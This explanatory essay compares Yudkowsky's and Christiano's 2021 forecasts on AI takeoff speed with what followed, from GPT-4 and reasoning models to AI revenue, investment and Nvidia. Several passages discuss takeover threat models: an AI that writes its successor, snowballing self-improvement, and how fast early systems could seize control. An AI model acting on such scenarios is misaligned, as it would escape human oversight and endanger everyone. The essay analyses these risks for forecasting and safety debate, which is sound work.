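# How Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who expect an abrupt AI takeoff read ChatGPT and GPT-4

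## What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about in 2021

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both take the danger of AI seriously, but they disagree about the years before the most powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has warned for about two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Christiano ran research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, then founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. He expects a gradual takeoff (he calls it "slow"), in which weaker AI systems transform the economy over years before the strongest ones arrive. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt takeoff, also known as "fast", "hard" or "foom", in which a system passes some threshold and overtakes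 the world before its precursors have had a comparable effect.

They argued about this in online chats in the autumn of 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the first of those sessions on 22 November. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat version of a model from its GPT-3.5 series. The more capable GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Both are large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Whether either release supports Yudkowsky or Christiano depends on what each had committed to beforehand.

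### Two pictures of the world economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) wanted something easier to check. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At the 3–4% Christiano gave as the current rate, doubling takes around twenty years. His "slow" takeoff would therefore still be the fastest growth in history, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

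Christiano's slow takeoff could also look quite sudden from inside. A reply in the online discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. If human output stays at 100 while AI output climbs from about 1 to 100 over four years, the total goes 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, and then reaches 400 a year later. Annual growth over the four years is about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. The four-year doubling still comes before the one-year doubling, but only barely, and it needs a little ordinary growth in human output. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and Christiano's thesis would fail.

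Yudkowsky's main scenario has none of these intermediate years. Growth stays near 5% a year and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He expects world output to stay on trend because so much of it depends on permission. He says a vaccine takes a day to design but years to get approved, and cheap AI-built houses would run into the same laws that stop people building houses now. He also thinks a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is worth little to the economy if nobody will build new cities around it. In his view, only an AI able to bypass such obstacles would change the growth figures, and by then it would be too late to measure anything.

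The two men disagree about the thesis as literally stated. A four-year doubling would show early that Christiano was right, but Yudkowsky, as Christiano remarked, doesn't get to win until doom. Neither man was certain. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Christiano's premises and Yudkowsky's objections

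Christiano argued that if a line of research is worth a lot, many people will work on it and the field will become crowded. In 2021 he estimated annual spending at roughly $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware, and he expected trillions by the time AI was close to transforming the world. Yudkowsky answered that investors often fund work close to a discovery rather than the discovery itself. Plenty of people were investing in travelling machines when the Wright brothers built their Flyer. Companies were spending billions on better software in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, yet no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's computers was building anything similar. He thought Christiano was describing a world where investors already know which research will pay off. Christiano replied that the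 Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that flight became an industry as it improved.

The next premise is that crowded fields improve in small steps, since the people already there have found the easy gains. AlphaGo is the obvious test, and the two men discussed it at length. By Christiano's figures, Go programs gained about one "stone" of strength a year from 1980 to 2015. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, which roughly fits that trend. A later version then added around eight more. Christiano first estimated that this was five or six years ahead of trend, then revised that to about ten after recalculating in Elo points (the rating scale used in chess). He granted that ten was a lot bigger than five. He explained the jump by saying that only individual programmers had worked on Go until a large laboratory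 took it up.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the stone as a unit after the fact to make the jump look smaller. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014. But his own final estimate was that Go strength by calendar year did show a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. He guessed that the curve would look smooth if plotted against money spent, but he had no such curve to show. AlphaGo therefore counts against the idea that AI progress is always steady, but only a little against the claim that it is steady where many people are already trying.

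The last premise is that whatever a world-changing system does, an earlier one did slightly worse. If some AI could take over the world in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month. Christiano adds that the slightly worse system would have had almost as large an effect, and Yudkowsky objected most strongly to this step. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the planet, and that no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas ended up with 10% of its market value. He also said that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not just Flyers that went 80% slower.

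Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, and things people optimise for tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky accepted this difference but still disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that a modest number of genetic changes turned an animal that could not build a nuclear plant into one that could, without any selection for building nuclear plants. He concluded that some mechanism of thought must exist that, once found, carries over to very many domains at once. He calls this mechanism the core of generality, and he thought GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, lacked it. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, Christiano thought the essential technology already existed in something like GPT-3 and needed steady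 scaling up, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build it.

These examples show that the last premise can fail, but not how often it fails when the stakes are high. Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies with the kind of impact Yudkowsky had in mind, and he considered the bomb itself the most extreme case that was plausible. Building it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

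Yudkowsky also used nuclear physics to illustrate his view. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces is called the multiplication factor. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.999, about 368 are left after 1,000 generations and effectively none after 10,000. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000. A 0.2% change in the factor therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If an AI's ability to improve AI works like this, its being "mediocre at self-improvement" gives little warning before it becomes great at it.

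The arithmetic is right, but the speed of growth also depends on how long a generation lasts. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in about 693 generations. That is quick when a generation lasts a small fraction of a second, but it would take 58 years if a generation were a month of research. Christiano's argument is about this speed. He expects AI to take over the work of improving AI when it does so about as fast as people do, so doublings of AI output that used to take a year would then take six months, then three. Yudkowsky did not accept that the pace of AI progress could be measured, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

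Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who joined the later sessions, identified what Christiano agreed was probably the main disagreement, which was how long the first AI systems capable of taking over the world would need to do it. Current systems, left to themselves, would never take over, but at some point systems will be able to do so in a finite time. Yudkowsky expects that time to be short from the start, while Christiano expects it to be long at first and then shrink year by year.

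### Four things that can jump

People who say that AI "jumped" may have any of four things in mind, and the two theories bear on them very unequally.

| What jumps | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| A technical measure, such as a test score for a given model size | Large jumps are rare, and rarer the more crowded the field | Some trends will break upward; he can't name which |
| Usefulness on a task | Rises steadily through the human range | May leap once the last missing piece is in place |
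| Revenue or economic effect | Rises steadily to enormous levels before the end | Mostly held down by regulation until the end |
| Public attention | Almost no constraint | Almost no constraint |

Christiano's theory makes its tightest predictions about economic effect. He would find it crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year from it. He also said that any big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He was a little less strict about usefulness. He expected poor coding assistants to be followed by slightly better ones, with the size of the visible steps depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. That qualification matters for ChatGPT, because if a company improves a model privately for a year and then releases it to everybody, the public will see a sudden jump where the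 company's engineers saw gradual progress.

Yudkowsky's theory makes firm predictions about the end of AI development but allows for many paths to it. He said he would have felt little right to be surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. When a test already had two years of steady results, he would often extrapolate the trend as Christiano would. This made it hard to find anything to bet on, though they eventually identified some numerical disagreements, including one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

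Christiano had written that everyone will probably already be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerges. Yudkowsky thought this naive about how societies respond, and pointed to officials' unhurried response to Covid. He also observed that the world reacted abruptly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, whether or not some smaller attack had foreshadowed them. Christiano said that early deep-learning prototypes had brought "giant fast changes in people's views". Both men thought opinion could shift suddenly, and neither tied such shifts to a jump in the underlying technology.

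### EfficientZero, or how to score a surprise

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that a new result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which Yudkowsky considered the central model for approaching general AI and on which DeepMind had spent real effort. A leap far beyond MuZero would mean that serious investment had not made progress smooth at the frontier he cared about most.

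Christiano replied that hardly anybody had been working on this benchmark. MuZero's designers had not aimed at learning from so little play, and a much smaller academic group held the previous record. Combining two existing methods would have beaten that record by a good margin. The independent writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames to match the new program. On that basis, Christiano roughly estimated the gains in successive years at fourfold, twofold and fourfold, which is fast but hardly a break from the trend.

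Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the conversation hadn't paused at that point. Yudkowsky admitted that he had first thought the gain was one or two orders of magnitude, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress and didn't challenge Christiano's view. Later that month he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point". Both added that the size of the gain was still unclear and that the point was small.

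To score the two forecasters fairly, Christiano suggested taking five events to which Yudkowsky gives a 20% chance and he himself gives 5%. Epistemic credit is usually measured in bits, and a forecaster earns one bit for having given the actual outcome twice the probability a rival gave it. If none of the five events happens, Christiano earns about 1.2 bits. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky comes out about one bit ahead. A single spectacular result therefore counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but only after subtracting the credit he loses on the events that didn't happen. Yudkowsky more or less said himself that he had made partly this mistake with EfficientZero, when he rushed back with exciting news without accounting for the dull results.

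Yudkowsky reasonably complained that whenever he named an event, he was told that the present world was too unlike the conditions Christiano's theory was about. And if neglected areas of AI can still advance abruptly, perhaps the decisive system will come from one of them. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening. To make that commitment more definite, he ranked fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari from very little play, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. Anything near transformative AI would be far more crowded than any of these. He estimated that language modelling in 2021 was still a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

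He also said how much a surprise at each scale would count against his view. A big surprise close to transformative AI would falsify it, and a single one a few orders of magnitude short of that would seriously challenge it. At smaller scales, jumps only become less likely as more people enter the field, and their probability never reaches zero.

A large jump in language models in 2022 would have fallen in the middle of this scale. It should have surprised Christiano more than EfficientZero did and reduced his credibility somewhat, without refuting him. The kind of jump also mattered. He already allowed that an important task might see one innovation worth a tenfold increase in model size, and he considered a halving of training cost normal. A gain well beyond that would have counted against him, as would an unknown team overtaking OpenAI and Google. A model on the existing trend from a well-funded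 laboratory would have hardly counted against him, even if it attracted a vast audience.

A break in a technical trend would have been evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but only to the extent that he had given it a higher probability than Christiano had. It would not have confirmed his idea of a core of generality. He expected the world to end soon after that core was discovered, and he doubted that developers could reach it by what he called "Stack More Layers", making a model bigger without new ideas in its design. If the next models improved a great deal through size alone, that would, if anything, have slightly favoured Christiano.

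## The forecasts they put on record, and how they came out

### Why they made so few bets

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano offered to bet on the economic value of language and coding models after two, five and ten years, the models' test scores, the size of various industries, the price of computing power, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky named none, saying that he knew little about the period before the end and expected messy things "Suddenly Popping Up one day" that he could not list beforehand.

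Cotra suggested betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would beat their trend, for a given model size, within two or three years. When she, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the idea, Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected both sides to look up how often trends had broken before and arrive at the same probability.

Christiano was irritated because Yudkowsky kept saying that people who reason like Christiano get "caught flat-footed" by events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano answered that anyone who says this must be able to predict something in advance. He could accept that their theories differed only about the end, but then Yudkowsky should stop claiming the better record.

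Yudkowsky replied that "trend lines permit anything", because people look back and find a line that leads to what happened. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that a $10 million supercomputer would have the power needed for a humanlike mind before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Later readers can pick whichever date looks better. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no better forecast for AlphaGo. Skilled forecasters gave it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he hadn't disagreed.

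Christiano's rule is the right one for judging the forecasts, and it also answers Yudkowsky's complaint, because nobody can refit a line once the forecast is written down. Yudkowsky proposed a looser version, in which both men would say where they thought AI was going over the next three years and somebody would check afterwards. The transcripts contain enough numbers and firm expectations for such a check.

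### GPT-4 and "Stack More Layers"

In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he didn't necessarily expect GPT-4 to beat the trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI could easily afford a model ten times the size of GPT-3, with 1.75 trillion weights (the adjustable numbers in the network), but apparently wasn't building one. He guessed that "Stack More Layers just basically stopped scaling in real output quality" at GPT-3's level. Other commenters recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of a model not much bigger than GPT-3 but trained with far more computing power. Yudkowsky added that this would be a very different and "unnerving" development.

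Yudkowsky was right about perplexity but wrong about quality. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final score on a measure like perplexity from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. As for quality, OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth, and people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts. OpenAI has never published the model's size, but unofficial reports in 2023 put it at about 1.8 trillion weights. If those reports are right, the model that performed this well was almost exactly the one Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was avoiding.

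Yudkowsky made a milder version of the guess in a conversation with Carl Shulman, a researcher whose views on AI progress are close to Christiano's. Shulman expected that as models' test scores rose, people would keep finding them more sensible. Yudkowsky said he "would not be terribly surprised" if GPT-4 kept to the trend on benchmarks but seemed hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman was right, but this counts against Yudkowsky less than the comment on LessWrong does, because he was leaving a possibility open rather than making a forecast.

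Yudkowsky also reasoned that, if Christiano was right, somebody should be willing to spend $120 million to train GPT-4, since GPT-3 had cost about $12 million. With better algorithms as well, GPT-4 should have 30 to 40 times as much effective computing power behind it as GPT-3. Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky had already counted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, and GPT-4 was another success for it. But he had also warned that a forecast of steady improvement loses more when it fails than it gains each time it holds.

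He thought the trend was more likely to fail somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than at the next step, and he had a point. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* quotes a press report that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Increasing model size still helped, but it was no longer the main source of progress.

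Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had ruled out what replaced it. Christiano's expectation of steady scaling allowed for a different training objective, and Yudkowsky expected at least one big architectural innovation by about GPT-6. To clarify what would count as big, Christiano listed some possible changes and Yudkowsky rated them. Yudkowsky was tempted to call "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network handles each word, a small change. He thought a hundredfold increase in the text a model can read at once would be more of a game-changer, and that random internal steps trained by reward sounded large.

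In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reward to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. That looks much like the last item on Christiano's list, but OpenAI mainly changed how the model learned, which Christiano had allowed for, and kept the same basic kind of network, so both men could reasonably count o1 in their favor.

### Sudden gains in ability

The size of the gain from o1 fits Christiano's forecast less well. He had predicted that single ideas would matter less and less as the field grew. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind all the GPT models, had matched earlier translation systems with roughly a tenth of the computing power on one language pair and a hundredth on another. This surprised Christiano, and he counted it as evidence against his own view. Yudkowsky expected more gains that large. Christiano didn't, and said that within a few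 years even a gain equivalent to quadrupling the computing power would be very surprising.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model in mid-2024, solved about 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while o1, which was trained to reason before answering, solved 74%. GPT-4.5, which outside estimates credit with about ten times GPT-4's training computation, solved 37% without this training. On this exam, learning to reason raised the score more than a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. Shulman had said that "huge kinks" in progress on programming and competition mathematics would be a sign that Yudkowsky's picture was correct, if they came from a discovery rather than from more spending. He meant a discovery with much more impact than the transformer, and it isn't clear that o1 qualifies. o1 also took more computation per answer and helped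 far less with tasks such as ordinary writing. I would still count it as the best technical evidence for Yudkowsky in the record.

Christiano more accurately predicted who would make such discoveries. The idea came from one of the richest laboratories in the field, and others copied it within months.

Yudkowsky made one general forecast of his own about speed: the time AI took to go from competent at a narrow task to better than the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected this to take years rather than decades in most fields. Yudkowsky foresaw that collecting data might not settle their disagreement, because he would say the times were shrinking as he had predicted and Christiano would say they were following the trend.

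Mathematics fits the forecast well. In 2024 GPT-4o failed most of a school competition paper, and in November 2026 AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Driving doesn't fit, since five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005, but nineteen years later robotaxis served the public in only a handful of American cities. The forecast seems to hold where a computer can practise easily and check its own answers. Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for it, because Christiano expected nearly the same thing.

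The difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky is clearer in their forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis, because both gave numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave about a 40% chance that AI would prove it before the end of the world if the end came within roughly five years, and perhaps 65% if it took longer. He picked the example because he suspected that AI might find a proof without being close to general intelligence, and so without much effect on the economy.

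The proof came first. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3% in 2025. The two men forecast slightly different events, but if we use Yudkowsky's figures as his odds on Christiano's version, he gains between a quarter of a bit and one bit of epistemic credit. Christiano had said beforehand that such a proof would not surprise him much, since formal mathematics might be one of the easier useful things for AI to do.

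### Translation and self-driving cars

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what life would be like in 2024. Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median prediction was yes. He expected text translation to be about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought speech translation would probably work too, with more delay, but that ordinary video calls would not yet include it.

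This was a good forecast. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation between English and Italian in May 2024, and Google announced speech translation for its video calls a year later. Christiano's business predictions were less accurate. He expected Google to have a fairly large lead and the price to be about a cent a word. Text translation with GPT-4o cost a few thousandths of a cent a word, and the breakthrough came from general chatbots as much as from dedicated translation products.

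Yudkowsky had predicted that last part. He reasoned that GPT-3 must at some level understand what it reads, so the same technology should be capable of really good translation, even if few people were working on it. He told Shulman that he would look for an upward break from working universal translators, and that he wouldn't be shocked if the next GPT made them possible. He was less hopeful that they would help people find work across borders.

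Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave its rival Waymo a 10% chance of having spread to about half of the big US cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver's attention, and Waymo was open to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By Christiano's figures, there was a 60% chance that both companies would fall short. Yudkowsky gave no figures to compare with Christiano's.

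### Revenue, investment and Nvidia

The conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano on 14 September 2021 contains the main forecasts about money. Christiano expected Codex to start at under $10 million a year in revenue and then double every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives the following ceiling:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
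| Revenue, $ million | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

By November 2025 Cursor, a coding tool from the start-up Anysphere, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Claude Code, a similar product from the AI company Anthropic, reached the same rate that month, about six months after its general release, and passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Claude Code alone was then earning at about eight times the ceiling for all of 2026, and its revenue had grown much faster than doubling once a year.

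Yudkowsky suggested a bet that Christiano would win if coding revenue grew as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as this one. They never agreed on terms, but the result favors Yudkowsky. It doesn't much damage Christiano's broader theory, because his mistake was expecting the revenue too late.

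That broader theory predicted investment well. Christiano pictured AI companies with huge valuations, a rush to build chip factories and trillions of dollars going into research and hardware. He thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would stop AI from earning that much. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on AI. The research firm Gartner had forecast more than $2 trillion of AI spending worldwide in 2026, though its total includes phones and computers with AI features.

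So the investment Christiano predicted has largely arrived, but the revenue has not. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. Investors were paying mostly for profits they hoped would come later, as Christiano had also predicted. The money went into data centres, chips and software, which face few regulatory obstacles. Shulman and Christiano had both pointed to such industries when Yudkowsky talked about housing and medicine.

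Yudkowsky had said that once spending on a single AI megaproject passed $50 billion, an observer should start to think the world looked a little more like the one Christiano expected. At $10 trillion, the evidence for Christiano's view would be about twenty to one. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre programme with a planned budget of $500 billion over four years. If Stargate counts as one project, its planned budget is ten times the lower threshold. If Yudkowsky meant the cost of training one model, as he put it in a later session, no publicly known training run comes close to $50 billion.

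They also disagreed about when AI would automate AI research. Christiano said this would happen gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the work sounded like something from after the end, though he didn't want to be definite. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Partial automation before the end of the world fits Christiano's forecast, but the estimated rise over those six months is faster than "gradually" suggests.

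Christiano's most clearly wrong forecast was about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. He thought rivals would erode its large markup and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was willing to use TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison. For a year he was ahead, as Nvidia's shares lost about 40% and TSMC's about a third. Then ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. By late October 2025 Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, about nine times its value at the time of the forecast, while TSMC's shares had risen about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% of revenue to about 75%.

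Yudkowsky gets no credit for this because he said he had no counterprediction. Christiano had told him he was welcome to make one, but that without one he could not say afterwards that reality had proved him right.

| Forecast from 2021 | Outcome | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: bigger models stopped giving better output at GPT-3's level | GPT-4 was much better | Christiano |
| Yudkowsky: a big architectural change by about GPT-6 | Reasoning models; whether they count is disputed | Neither |
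| Christiano: gains from single ideas will shrink | Reasoning training beat a tenfold increase in scale on one exam | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky: ever less time from competence to beyond the best humans | True in mathematics, not in driving | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Riemann hypothesis proved before 7% world growth: Christiano 1/3, Yudkowsky roughly 40–65% | Proved in November 2026; growth near 3% | Yudkowsky, by up to one bit |
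| Christiano: good live translation in 2024 | Right on quality, wrong on price and on Google's lead | Christiano, mostly |
| Christiano: Tesla probably without full self-driving in 2024 | Correct | Christiano, with no rival forecast |
| Christiano: coding revenue under $10 million, doubling yearly | Billions by early 2026 | Yudkowsky |
| Christiano: trillions in AI investment and revenue | Investment near that level, revenue far below | Christiano, so far |
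| Christiano: AI research automated gradually | Partly automated by 2026, with a steep rise | Christiano |
| Christiano: Nvidia falls behind other AI companies | Right for a year, then badly wrong | Neither |

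## What Yudkowsky and like-minded writers said about ChatGPT and GPT-4

### ChatGPT as "a commercialization"

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky whether it was a big leap towards AI or an incremental step that had happened to catch the public's attention. In the *Full Transcript* of the episode, he answers that GPT-3 was the big leap and that ChatGPT was "a commercialization" of it. He said ChatGPT would seem like a giant leap to people who had never heard of GPT-3, but that the technology behind it dated from about 2018.

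Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero. People kept finding prompts that got smarter answers out of it, but each one improved it only a little, and taking over the world would need a very large improvement. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to predict what a person would say next. OpenAI had trained it so heavily to make such predictions that he thought the missing abilities probably weren't there.

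Yudkowsky thought ChatGPT was far more general than the AI of 2018, and he couldn't say whether it was more or less general than a chimpanzee. But he counted it as the same generation as GPT-3. In his view, the jump in November 2022 was in the number of people who knew about language models.

He hoped that the technology would stop improving with this generation or the next, and that a ten-year slump in AI would follow. Language models were good for jobs where 80% accuracy is enough, but not for jobs like driving, and he hoped nobody could fix that. He didn't predict a slump, though, because he expected some of the money going into AI to produce results, and even 1% of $10 billion is a lot. OpenAI had already finished training the next generation, GPT-4, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT.

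Yudkowsky described on Bankless a catastrophe that starts with a big advance inside a research laboratory. The laboratory might spend ten times as much on chips, invent something as important as the transformer, or get last year's idea to work efficiently. Its AI then crosses a critical threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and the gains snowball. Any number of harmless chatbots could come before this, so ChatGPT did not test this scenario.

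He made much the same point that summer on a panel with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published a transcript. Yudkowsky said that ChatGPT was unlikely to kill everyone in its present state, but that companies would keep improving such systems and he saw no obvious point at which they would have to stop.

### GPT-4 and the call for a halt

GPT-4 changed what Yudkowsky expected. He made his main statements about it within a few weeks of its release in March 2023, so they are better read as one reaction than as several changes of mind.

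On 29 March an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and a cap on computing power that would fall as training methods became more efficient. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

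Yudkowsky's argument in TIME rests on what smarter-than-human AI would do, and he names no date for its arrival. He mentions the "giant capability step" from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only to argue that if GPT-5 were another step of the same size, nobody could justifiably go on saying that such systems were probably not self-aware.

The next day he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel, who released the interview on his podcast in April. Patel worried that calling for a halt over a harmless system would look like crying wolf. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous but gave two reasons not to wait for GPT-5. By then companies might have built something like GPT-4.5 into everything, which would make stopping harder. Algorithms would also keep improving, letting developers do more with the same computing power, so a later halt would begin when they were closer to building a dangerous system. Both reasons would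 hold even if GPT-4 had been as good as he expected.

Yudkowsky told Patel that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had expected the approach to reach. He had noticed that he had erred in one direction, and he didn't want to repeat the error with every new model. He still thought it more likely than not that GPT-5 wouldn't end the world, but he was no longer willing to say the same of GPT-6. He was only declining to rule out a catastrophe, so it would count little against him if neither model caused one.

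Yudkowsky refused to give Patel a timeline, saying that putting probabilities on dates made him stupider. He had become more pessimistic mostly at least five years earlier, and if anything, events had moved more slowly than he expected. GPT-4 was therefore not the model that convinced him the end was near.

On Lex Fridman's podcast at the end of March, Yudkowsky said he had expected a series of separate discoveries like the transformer, and then a final one that produced something clearly general. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably used much the same design as GPT-3 with about twenty times the computing power, and the result, GPT-4, was "maybe just barely" a general intelligence. He suggested that GPT-5 might be more clearly one, and that turning back would then be even harder.

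### What exactly surprised him

In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that the "stack more layers" method would stall at a lower level than GPT-4 later reached. He expected the trend in quality to flatten, but it continued. Someone who had simply assumed the trend would continue would have been less surprised than he was.

His one caveat was that OpenAI might have done more than stack layers, since it hadn't disclosed how it built GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer but withholds its size, its training method and the computing power used to train it.

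The report does show that the result was no surprise to OpenAI on the measure it tracked most closely. This measure is the model's loss, which is perplexity expressed on a different scale. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted their losses to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The last term, c, is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would cut the removable part by about 11%, and ten thousand times would cut it by about 37%.

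OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by extending the curve at least ten-thousandfold in computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without looking at any partial results, and tested it on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The actual loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

This rules out a sudden jump in GPT-4's ability to predict text beyond what smaller models built in the same way would suggest. It doesn't rule out a jump between methods. If OpenAI had found a much more efficient way to train models, the small models would have benefited too, and the whole curve would have moved down. Detecting that would require comparing GPT-4's curve with GPT-3's, and OpenAI hasn't published the information needed to do this.

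### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Patel asked whether the steady fall in loss should make Yudkowsky expect gradual progress. Yudkowsky repeated his complaint from 2021 that people can always find a smooth line underneath a large jump. He said that, as seen from outside OpenAI, GPT-4 had suddenly acquired a batch of abilities that GPT-3.5 lacked, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted them.

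Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. So an improvement that looks modest to an engineer who measures individual steps turns a useless product into a useful one for a customer who needs the whole task done.

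OpenAI did predict some of GPT-4's programming performance, though. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. So Yudkowsky's claim was too strong in the case of programming.

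It holds up better elsewhere, since OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. OpenAI's example is Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone extending the trend would have got the direction wrong. This is a real break in a measured trend, but on one narrow test that researchers had chosen because larger models did badly on it.

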